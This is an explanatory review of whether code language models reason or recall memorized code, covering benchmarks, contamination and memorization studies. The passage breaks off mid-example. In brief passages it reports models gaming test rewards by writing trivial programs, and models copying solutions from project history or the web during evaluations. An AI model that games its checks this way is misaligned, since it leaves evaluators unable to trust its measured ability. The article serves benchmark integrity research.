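# Do code language models reason about programs or match patterns? How training data and prompt length limit their reliability

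## How code models are trained and tested, and what each answer predicts

A code model is a language model that people use to write computer programs, explain them or predict what they will do. People now use OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models for this, among other things. Codex, which OpenAI presented in 2021, was an early model made for programming. All of these models are first trained to continue text, much of which is code. Some researchers think this teaches a model to work out what a program does, while others think the model reproduces patterns it has seen, which usually fit because so much programming is repetitive. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the output, because a model that depends on having seen similar code should do well on common tasks and go wrong on unusual ones, possibly without any sign of error.

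### Training

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, numbers and punctuation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". These divisions do not always follow meaning. For example, GPT-3 reads 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

Training starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable, and repeats this billions of times. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and continues.

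In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* how they built Codex by continuing to pre-train GPT models on Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or malformed, which left 159 GB. They also added tokens for runs of spaces, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary prose made training faster but, surprisingly, did not improve the final result.

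Post-training is the further training that follows pretraining, using instructions, human feedback or tasks with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues tried an early version with correct solutions to contest problems and functions from open-source projects. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many programs, a computer tests each one, and the algorithm makes the choices behind the passing programs more probable. A program that passes earns the same reward whether it is familiar or one that no human has written. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, found that training against a single automated signal encourages models to game it, for example by learning to write trivial programs.

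Two further developments, reasoning models and coding agents, change what a test result means. A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate steps before it answers, so it can trace a loop step by step first. A coding agent is a model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it edit files, run code, read the error messages and try again. (One current harness shares the name Codex with the 2021 model.) In the older arrangement, single-pass generation, the model writes the whole program in one response and cannot run it. An agent can run its program to see what it does instead of working that out beforehand, so its successes are weaker evidence about what the model can work out unaided, though they may be what a user cares about.

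### HumanEval and pass@k

Before Codex, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues compared resemblance scores for right and wrong Codex answers to the same problem and found that the two groups overlapped heavily, so they graded answers by running the code.

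HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem, 7.7 tests on average. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had a 17% chance of solving this problem in a single attempt and a 90% chance of solving a simpler one, adding one to every element of a list.

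Those are chances because the model samples its tokens, and two attempts at one problem can differ. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples n, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaging over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random handful of k samples contains only failures. Suppose n is 10 and c is 3. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5 there are 21 all-failing handfuls among 252 possible ones, which gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83 and is biased.)

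A user who needs the program to be right every time would judge the same ten samples very differently. Only three are correct, so no five of them can all pass. A model can therefore have a high pass@5 even if it usually fails.

In 2021, Codex-12B scored 28.8% at pass@1 on HumanEval, while GPT-3 solved none of the problems. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on HumanEval+, a version of the same problems with more demanding tests, and found pass@1 scores between 90.7% and 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 95.2%, and each solved 94.5% of the problems in all five attempts. Giving the models a Python interpreter changed their scores by between −1.0 and +1.7 points, which is not surprising because the scores were already so high.

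On harder tasks, models can still succeed occasionally without succeeding reliably. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers code for finite element analysis, an engineering method that divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it behaves. The table gives the share of tasks that each of three models solved at least once in three attempts and the share it solved all three times, first in a single pass and then as an agent in the OpenHands harness.

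| Model | At least once, single pass | All three, single pass | At least once, agent | All three, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 65.9% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 52.4% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 38.8% | 76.5% | 37.6% |

The agent setup mostly helped the two stronger models repeat solutions they had previously found only occasionally. Luna found more solutions but did not repeat them more reliably. Running the code may not explain all of the improvement, since an agent also gets more steps. Kadam compared quality-improving techniques at equal numbers of model calls and found that much of their reported advantage over a single attempt came from the extra calls.

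### Contamination

Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. A test is *contaminated* if its problems or solutions are in the training data, and a correct answer may then show only that the model was trained on the question. Removing exact copies from the training data does not eliminate contamination. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that rephrased copies get through the filters and can still affect scores.

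The clearest demonstration that models memorize test material comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the bug report doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes.

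OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not consistently solved, and judged that 59.4% of them, about 82, had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. According to Kadam, the leading system had nevertheless reached 97% by September 2026. If that figure covers all 500 tasks with their original tests, the system failed only 15 and so passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about naming conventions, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

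Contamination describes the data and does not establish *memorization*, which means that a model reproduces a particular training example, in wording or in behavior, where a model that had not seen the example would not. A model may have seen a solution and still be able to find it alone, so contamination makes a high score uninformative without making it false. Kadam's experiments show how hard the two are to distinguish. On the two models that started out strongest, almost every technique for improving code quality lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by nearly ten points. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, the same techniques made no clear difference to correctness. The extra instructions may have disrupted the recall of memorized answers, or the scores may have been so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. Kadam mentions both contamination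 and the ceiling, but the data do not show which explanation is right.

Solutions can also leak during the test itself, since an agent with internet access may find the published fix. FrontierCode, a newer test from the company Cognition, gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting pages that contain the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Besides checking whether a change passes tests, FrontierCode assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept it (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

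### Predictions in place of a vague question

Experiments can test whether a model reasons or matches patterns when each side predicts the effect of a *perturbation*, a controlled change to a problem, program or input. Without such predictions, either side can explain almost any result in its own terms. A system that recalls examples should fail when the wording, the language or the rules change, while one that applies the language's *semantics*, the rules that fix what a program does when it runs, should keep working.

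A model that reasons may still make mistakes, and it should make more of them as the number of steps grows. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will finish ten steps correctly 82% of the time and fifty steps only 36% of the time. The drop in accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw when they chained instructions together for Codex is therefore compatible with both accounts. A better test keeps the number of steps fixed and varies how common the material is. Errors should become more frequent on rarer material if they come from missing examples, but not if they come from mistakes at individual steps.

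Few researchers would now defend either extreme for every task. There is a good deal of room in between:

| What the model does | What should still work | What should break it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a solution | The same problem, perhaps lightly reworded | A changed requirement, to which the model gives the old answer |
| Adapts a familiar template | New names, numbers and conditions | A solution with an unfamiliar structure |
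| Applies a learned procedure | New programs and inputs under the usual rules, with slips on long ones | Changed rules, or a language that barely appeared in training |
| Follows newly stated rules | Changed rules as well, again with slips on long programs | Rules that the prompt leaves incomplete |

A model could answer the list problem from HumanEval in four ways. It could have stored that exact function. It could start from a general outline, "go through a list, keep what meets a condition, add it up", and fill in the condition. It could have a method for working with list positions that works for any list. Or it could apply the prompt's statement that positions now start at one.

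Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested nearly this case. They described to GPT-4 a fictional language, ThonPy, identical to Python except that list positions start at one, and had it solve HumanEval in ThonPy. Its pass@1 fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. For 53 of the problems, the original solution gives wrong results under the new rule. GPT-4 should score close to zero on those if it only recited Python solutions, and should match its ordinary score of 82.5% if it followed the new rule without difficulty. It scored 40.5%. With ten attempts per problem it found a correct program for 64.9% of them, which suggests that it could often follow the new rule but did not do so consistently.

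The new task may just be harder, and a human programmer with decades of Python habits might stumble too. Wu and colleagues concede that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect that they would adapt if they had time to think and revise. They also acknowledge that their setup may not have allowed the model an equivalent amount of effort. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can coexist in one model, which fits the 40.5% better than reasoning or reciting alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the gap should not be assumed to apply to current ones, but the logic of the test still holds.

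Ruis and colleagues found evidence for a learned procedure by tracing models' answers back to the training data instead of changing the questions. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pre-training documents. They estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer by mathematically approximating the effect of removing the document and retraining the model. They did this for forty factual questions and forty that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

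The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they existed elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents tended to show how to do that kind of problem, sometimes in code, and a document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for the others. This is evidence against plain recall and is what one would expect if the models had learned a method. However, the mathematical questions were easy ones that the models already answered well, and a method for slopes may not carry over to other problems, so the study doesn't establish how general the learned methods are.

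### Why "only a statistical model" does not settle it

Predicting the next token from statistics does not by itself rule out reasoning. Some people think it does, and therefore regard all this as unnecessary. Millière and Buckner call this inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can be described as hammers hitting strings, yet it still produces harmony. Critics would have to show that a next-token predictor cannot carry out the computation in question. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that if "just a next-token predictor" is a fair summary, then so is "just a number cruncher", which is equally true and even less informative.

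A training objective specifies which outputs count as good, but not how the model arrives at them. Suppose a line of code adds 5 and 7, and a comment after it gives the result. A network can predict "12" because it stored that line, because small numbers tend to follow small sums and it happened to pick the right one, or because it adds. Each of these improves its prediction on that line. Only adding keeps working on pairs of numbers that never appeared in training, so varied data should favor it, but one still has to check whether a given network learned to add.

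Training a model to predict the next token shapes what it learns but doesn't determine it. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. This is possible because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can build up a complicated calculation in small steps. But the theorem only shows that a suitable dataset exists, and nobody has shown that GitHub is one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a task on which models trained this way fail even on new examples of the kind they trained on, apparently because the task requires planning ahead. For current models, next-token prediction is also no longer the whole objective, since post-training rewards models for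 writing programs that pass tests.

A related argument, that text alone cannot convey meaning, also depends partly on what a trained model represents internally. Good behavior alone would not be conclusive either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up replies that a large team had written in advance. It would seem intelligent from the outside, but most philosophers agree that it would not be. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming by default that language models work like this machine, then trying to refute that assumption by testing the models on unfamiliar problems and examining the computations inside them.

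## Reworded data-science problems: DS-1000 and later tests of memorization

A small change to a well-known exercise can reveal that a model has memorized the solution, because the memorized solution will no longer be correct. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) tried this in *DS-1000* on numpy-100, a set of 100 short exercises in NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers. The set includes solutions, and GitHub users had copied it more than 4,700 times, so training data taken from GitHub probably contained the same solutions many times.

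### The numpy-100 pilot

Lai and colleagues selected 20 of the exercises and had Codex-002, a later version of Codex, write ten solutions to each. They then rewrote the exercises in two ways. A *surface perturbation* changes the wording or the surrounding code but not the correct solution. A *semantic perturbation* changes the correct solution, for example by asking for "min" instead of "max", while keeping the exercise equally difficult in the researchers' judgment.

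One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 array. NumPy's function for this, unravel_index, counts from zero, so the correct solution passes it 99. The table shows how the exercise changed and Codex-002's average score across all the exercises for each kind of version.

| Version | What it asks for | Correct solution | Codex-002, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The 100th element | unravel_index(99, (6,7,8)) | 72.5% |
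| Surface perturbation | The 100th element, in other words | unravel_index(99, (6,7,8)) | 50.8% |
| Semantic perturbation | The 99th element | unravel_index(98, (6,7,8)) | 23.6% |

After a semantic perturbation, Codex-002 still gave the original answer in 36% of cases. This is better evidence of recall than the fall in accuracy, because difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the model made that particular mistake so often. But if 23.6% of the attempts were right and 36% repeated the old answer, about 40% failed in some other way that recall of the original answer doesn't explain.

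The exercise in the table is a poor test of recall, because someone who forgot that NumPy counts from zero would copy the 99 from the new question into the function and write the old solution. Swapping "min" for "max" avoids this, since nothing in the new question suggests the old answer.

The result for surface perturbations is more surprising, because accuracy fell by 21.7 points even though the original solution was still correct. A model that had memorized the solution needed only to repeat it, so recall seems to have depended partly on the original wording. Some of these versions also required the model to complete a function instead of a few loose lines, which may account for part of the fall. With only 20 exercises, each worth five points, the exact percentages are rough, but the larger fall, from 72.5% to 23.6%, is hard to attribute to chance.

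### DS-1000

Lai and colleagues concluded that testing a model on problems taken directly from the web could greatly overstate its ability, so they altered more than half of the 1,000 problems in their test, DS-1000. The problems are based on 451 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and cover seven Python libraries for data analysis, plotting and machine learning. In the finished test, 451 problems keep the original task, 152 have a surface perturbation, 235 have a semantic one, and 162 are deliberately harder rewrites. The descriptions average 140 words, but the solutions only 3.6 lines.

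An answer must pass tests, 1.6 per problem on average, and for about a fifth of the problems it must also satisfy constraints on its form. For example, when a problem asks how to process a whole NumPy array in one operation, the grader rejects any answer containing a loop, which would give the same numbers more slowly. When the researchers checked a sample of accepted Codex-002 answers by hand, only 1.8% were wrong.

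Some tests also detect when a model reproduces a popular answer that doesn't meet the question's requirements. One user wanted the names of all table columns that contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The answer with the most votes ignored the exception, so Lai and colleagues corrected it in their reference solution and added the exception to the test.

The perturbations lowered accuracy much less on DS-1000 than on numpy-100. Codex-002 fell 3.4 points on problems with a surface perturbation, from 53.2% to 49.8%, and 9.0 points on those with a semantic one, from 47.2% to 38.2%. The deliberately harder rewrites cut accuracy from 46.8% to 21.0%, as expected. Lai and colleagues suggest that Codex-002 had memorized some Stack Overflow solutions too, but fewer of them or less firmly, because those solutions appear less often on the web than numpy-100 does. On this reading, recall depends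 on how often a particular solution recurs rather than on how much code the model has seen in a language or library overall.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. A numpy-100 exercise is one sentence with the same wording everywhere it appears. The DS-1000 problems are long, and the researchers had edited even the "original" versions to make them precise and runnable, so there was less verbatim text to trigger recall. The averages also combine very different results across libraries. After a semantic perturbation, accuracy fell only from 36.8% to 33.2% for Pandas, a library for tables, but from 65.1% to 30.5% for PyTorch, a library for neural networks. DS-1000 has only 11 semantically perturbed PyTorch problems, too few to determine why the results differ.

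Codex-002 had the best overall score in 2022, 43.3%. Later results are higher but difficult to interpret. The highest score on Wizwand's *Code Generation on DS-1000*, a web page that collects published scores, is 69.9%, from June 2025, for the method EG-CFG applied to the model DeepSeek-V3. The page lists no frontier model from 2026. Another Wizwand list, *Coding Ability on DS-1000*, has results from May 2026, and its highest score is 64.3%.

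These numbers are weak evidence about the limits of current models, partly because DS-1000 also measures whether a model can follow its answer format. Wizwand lists GPT-4o at 59.9%, while Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DSCodeBench*, measured 45.1%. They also found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.5% of DS-1000 but 7.4% of their own test, even though its solutions are about six times as long. The format probably lowered the DS-1000 score, since Ouyang and colleagues report that models often returned nothing or code with the wrong structure. Newer tests of data-science code use other problems and models. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), for example, covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

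### Comparing models that did and did not see the code

A perturbation can show that a model's success depends on details that shouldn't matter, or that the model fails to respond to details that should. It can't show what the model would have written without the original code in its training data. That requires a second model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on that code.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for code that a model rewrites instead of copying. The target model was trained on a given function, and the reference model was not. Training a new reference model for every function would be far too expensive, so they used earlier versions of the target models as references. For OLMo-3, whose training data is published, the reference was the version just before a late phase of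 pre-training and the target was the version just after it. They used similar pairs for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

Each model received the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, without the description of what the function does, and wrote the rest. Meeus and colleagues then compared its behavior with that of the original by running both on N inputs:

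similarity in behavior = (number of inputs on which both functions do the same) / N

"Do the same" is strict here. The two functions must return the same values, raise the same errors, print the same text and make the same changes to files and data. A function counts as *functionally memorized* if it meets three conditions:

- The target model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
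- The text of that version is not close to the original. Its BLEU score, which measures shared runs of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.75.
- The reference model's version behaves like the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

Running the functions was the hard part, because real code depends on other files, packages and online services. Meeus and colleagues used a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, to build a working environment for each function and write ten inputs for it. At least eight inputs had to run without error, and they had to exercise at least 80% of the function's lines and produce at least two different results. The agent reached a usable verdict for about 90% of functions, taking two to five minutes for each. Without an agent, the researchers could test only 12.8%.

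In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B reproduced the logic in a different arrangement, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, and its version matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The values can't be inferred from the function's first line, so they must have come from training.

Depending on the model and the programming language, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The rate was 1.0–3.4% for OLMo-3-32B and 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same data, so the larger model memorized more. Comparing text alone would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioral test flagged for OLMo-3-32B, because they fell below the threshold for textual similarity. Conversely, about two thirds of the functions that looked similar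 behaved differently, because they shared standard phrases or comments but not the logic.

These rates do not apply to code in general. Meeus and colleagues wanted to know whether models leak logic that a company would want to protect, so they had another language model select functions with distinctive content, such as hard-coded business rules. Ordinary code would give a different rate, and the reference model would succeed on much of it too. They also gave the models the exact text that preceded each function in training, which a user is unlikely to type by chance.

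The comparison can overestimate or underestimate memorization. The target model had trained on much more than the selected functions, and some of that extra material may have made it better at programming. If so, a few of its successes are generalization, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the code had also already appeared in the reference model's training data. Functions that the reference model had memorized would not count, which makes the rate too low.

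Meeus and colleagues also looked for near-copies of the functions in the training data, which tests more directly whether repetition leads to recall. The table shows the average number of near-copies per Python function, grouped by how closely OLMo-3-32B reproduced the functions.

| What the model reproduced | Near-copies in wording | Near-copies in meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | 4.76 | 54.66 |
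| The behavior, but not the wording | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

Models tended to recall the wording of code when that wording was repeated, as Lai and colleagues supposed, and to recall its logic when the logic was repeated in varied wording. The pattern held in all five languages studied when the researchers considered both kinds of repetition together. This is a correlation, and functions with many similar versions may also be easier to write, but the pattern fits the contrast between numpy-100 and DS-1000 well.

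It also makes the boundary between memorizing and learning less clear. A model that has seen eighty versions of a calculation, each written differently, and can now write another has done roughly what a student does with worked examples. Calling this memorization makes sense for a table of city values, which one can only know by having seen it. For a sorting method or a tax formula with a rationale, the same result could equally show that the model learned the procedure. The behavioral test shows that the target model's training made the difference, but it does not show whether the model would apply the logic correctly to a changed task. The semantic perturbations were meant to test that.

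Asking a language model whether two functions do the same thing takes less work than testing them for functional memorization. The best judge caught 68% of the functions that the agent's tests had identified and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only about 2% of the functions were true cases, so among 10,000 functions the judge would find about 134 of the 197 true cases and wrongly flag 98 others. This makes it more useful for choosing which functions to test than for replacing the tests.

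### Measuring how suddenly performance falls

Such comparisons are impossible for most models because their developers publish neither the training data nor earlier versions. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only the model's answers. They hypothesize that performance on memorized material collapses after a small change in wording, while performance on material the model has learned to handle declines gradually.

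They tested eight open code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 sets of problems, including writing code, writing tests, repairing bugs, finding security flaws and summarizing code. If the input was a description in English, another language model paraphrased it at five levels, each further from the original. If the input was code, they replaced more and more of its variable names with random ones. Each model answered three times at each level, and the researchers averaged its performance. The *sensitivity* of the model to an input is then the largest drop from one level to the next:

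sensitivity = max over j of (m_j − m_{j+1})

where m_j is the average performance at level j. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another scores 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. Both lose the same amount in total, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.6 and the second only 0.15.

Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on most of the code-writing tests. The clearest exception was StarCoder, which reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so a high value may be a sign of exposure. The data also included CodeContests, another of the tests, but StarCoder's sensitivity to that test did not stand out in the same way, so a low value cannot rule out exposure.

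This matters for the study's most surprising results. Many researchers suspect that training data includes Defects4J, a 2014 collection of 854 real bugs in Java projects, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5–0.8 on the other bug-repair tests, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have learned general patterns of bugs and repairs.

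Djiré and colleagues also offer the opposite explanation, that low sensitivity can result from thorough memorization. If a bug and its fix appear in training data very many times, with small variations, a model may learn to recall the fix even from a noisy version of the bug, and new variable names would then have little effect on its answer. A model that gives much the same answer whatever code it receives will also have low sensitivity. High values are ambiguous as well, since a model may fail on a paraphrase because it never properly learned the topic. All the models had values of 0.4–0.7 on test writing, which Djiré and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and not to leaked solutions.

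The method has two further weaknesses. It measures performance by how far an answer differs from a reference answer, and such measures can penalize a correct program for looking different, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex. It also uses only surface perturbations. In the numpy-100 pilot, the clearest evidence came from changing the task and getting the old answer back, and no amount of paraphrasing can produce that evidence. (The same idea works when a model has to predict a program's output: one changes the program and checks whether the prediction changes with it.)

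### Overlap between generated and published code

The training data of the strongest recent models is secret, but researchers can still compare what a model writes with what was already public. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole projects. In each of its 186 tasks, which cover 11 programming languages, an agent receives a detailed specification and an empty folder and has to build a complete program that passes every hidden test. The tasks come from public GitHub projects, but software engineers wrote new specifications and tests with a language model's help. The agents had no internet access, so they must have written any code that matched the original project either from memory or independently.

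The researchers measured the overlap in runs of 12 consecutive tokens, taken at every position in a file, so that a file of 1,000 tokens yields 989 runs. If G is the collection of runs in the generated code and R is the collection in the original, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

which is the share of the generated runs that also occur in the original. Twelve tokens can match by accident in routine code, but it is very unlikely that most of a project would.

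| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Some current models can evidently reproduce large parts of a public project from memory, but it is less clear how much this helped them. Ding and colleagues compared the success rate on tasks above 50% containment with the rate on the remaining tasks. The rate on the high-overlap tasks was 0.6 points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Claude Opus 5, and 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, chance alone could easily move these rates by nine or ten points, so the data are compatible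 with no benefit or a fairly large one.

A model could copy most of its code from a working project and still fail, partly because containment divides by the amount of generated code rather than the amount of original code. A model that reproduced a tenth of the original perfectly and wrote nothing else would score 100%. The agents generally wrote much less code than the original projects contain, and a single missing feature is enough to fail a task.

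GPT-5.6 Sol is the more interesting case for whether models can do without recall. It solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its code never shared more than 14.4% of its runs with the original, so copying cannot explain its success. Memorized logic in new wording might explain some of it, since textual measures missed over 90% of the cases of functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found in a much smaller model. But functional memorization affected at most a few percent of the functions they selected, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks require a whole project to work together.

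Overlap between the test problems and the training data raises a similar difficulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They found that models did better on the problems most similar to their pre-training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization could explain the gaps, but problems that resemble many others on the web may also be more ordinary and therefore easier. Separating these explanations would take a perturbation of the problems or a model that had not seen the data.

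### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, shows how memorization can affect a test that companies rely on. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to remove unfair ones. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

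Of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit, 35.5% had tests that required specific details of the original fix. In one case the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a repair that used any other name failed immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for things that the task description did not include. The original fix for one task addressed three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.

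The other reason was that models had seen the solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply a name that the bug report leaves out, which made the flawed tests more misleading. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The company also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, so higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

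This may help explain why memory made no clear difference in E2E-SWE. Ding and colleagues tried to make sure that the specification covered everything the tests checked, which left fewer hidden requirements that a model could meet by remembering the original project. On SWE-bench Verified, a memorized fix sometimes supplied requirements that the specification left out. How much memorization inflates a score therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as on the training data.

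The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in the decision, since a contaminated test can make rival models look better. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model as well as Anthropic's and Google's, and anyone can check the flaws in the tests, so the possible motive does little to weaken the case.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, a recommendation that lasted five months. It had found fewer and milder cases of memorized material there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit then found about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests or missing requirements, as in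 the older benchmark, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Ganhotra dates the audit to July 2026.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had by then dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history during the test. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for tests that experienced developers write for the purpose, instead of tasks collected from the history of public projects.

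## Programming languages with little training data, with and without an interpreter

Another way to keep a model from using memorized solutions is to pose the same problem in a different programming language. A model that depends on similar code should do worse as *training data coverage* falls. Coverage is the amount of text about a language in the model's training data, and researchers usually have to estimate it from public figures such as the number of GitHub repositories.

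### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on five *esoteric* languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and almost nobody uses for work. Companies therefore have little reason to train models on them. The languages are all Turing-complete, meaning that with enough memory they can carry out any calculation that Python can.

| Language | What a program consists of | GitHub repositories, May 2026 | Best score of any model |
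|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | One-character commands on a grid, which the computer follows in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters calculate by talking to each other | 11 | 2.5% |

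Python has 684,596 repositories by the same count, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and 62,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The count covers only repositories whose owners labeled them with the language's name, so the real numbers are higher for every language.

The test has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program has to print exactly the right output for each of six inputs. The models received each problem with roughly 80 to 140 lines of documentation about the language, including examples. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each language, so the problems themselves are easy for these models.

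Brainfuck shows how much the language adds. Its tape is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, and `+` and `-` change the current number by one. A comma reads one character of input and stores its numeric code, and a period prints the character whose code is in the cell. The computer repeats whatever stands between `[` and `]` until the current cell is zero. One model's first attempt at adding two integers was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which does the following with the input "5 7":

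| Commands | Effect | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads "5", which has code 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space, which has code 32 | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]`, first time | Adds one on the left, subtracts one on the right | 54 | 31 |
| `[<+>-]`, 31 more times | Continues until the right cell is zero | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints the character with code 85 | 85 | 0 |

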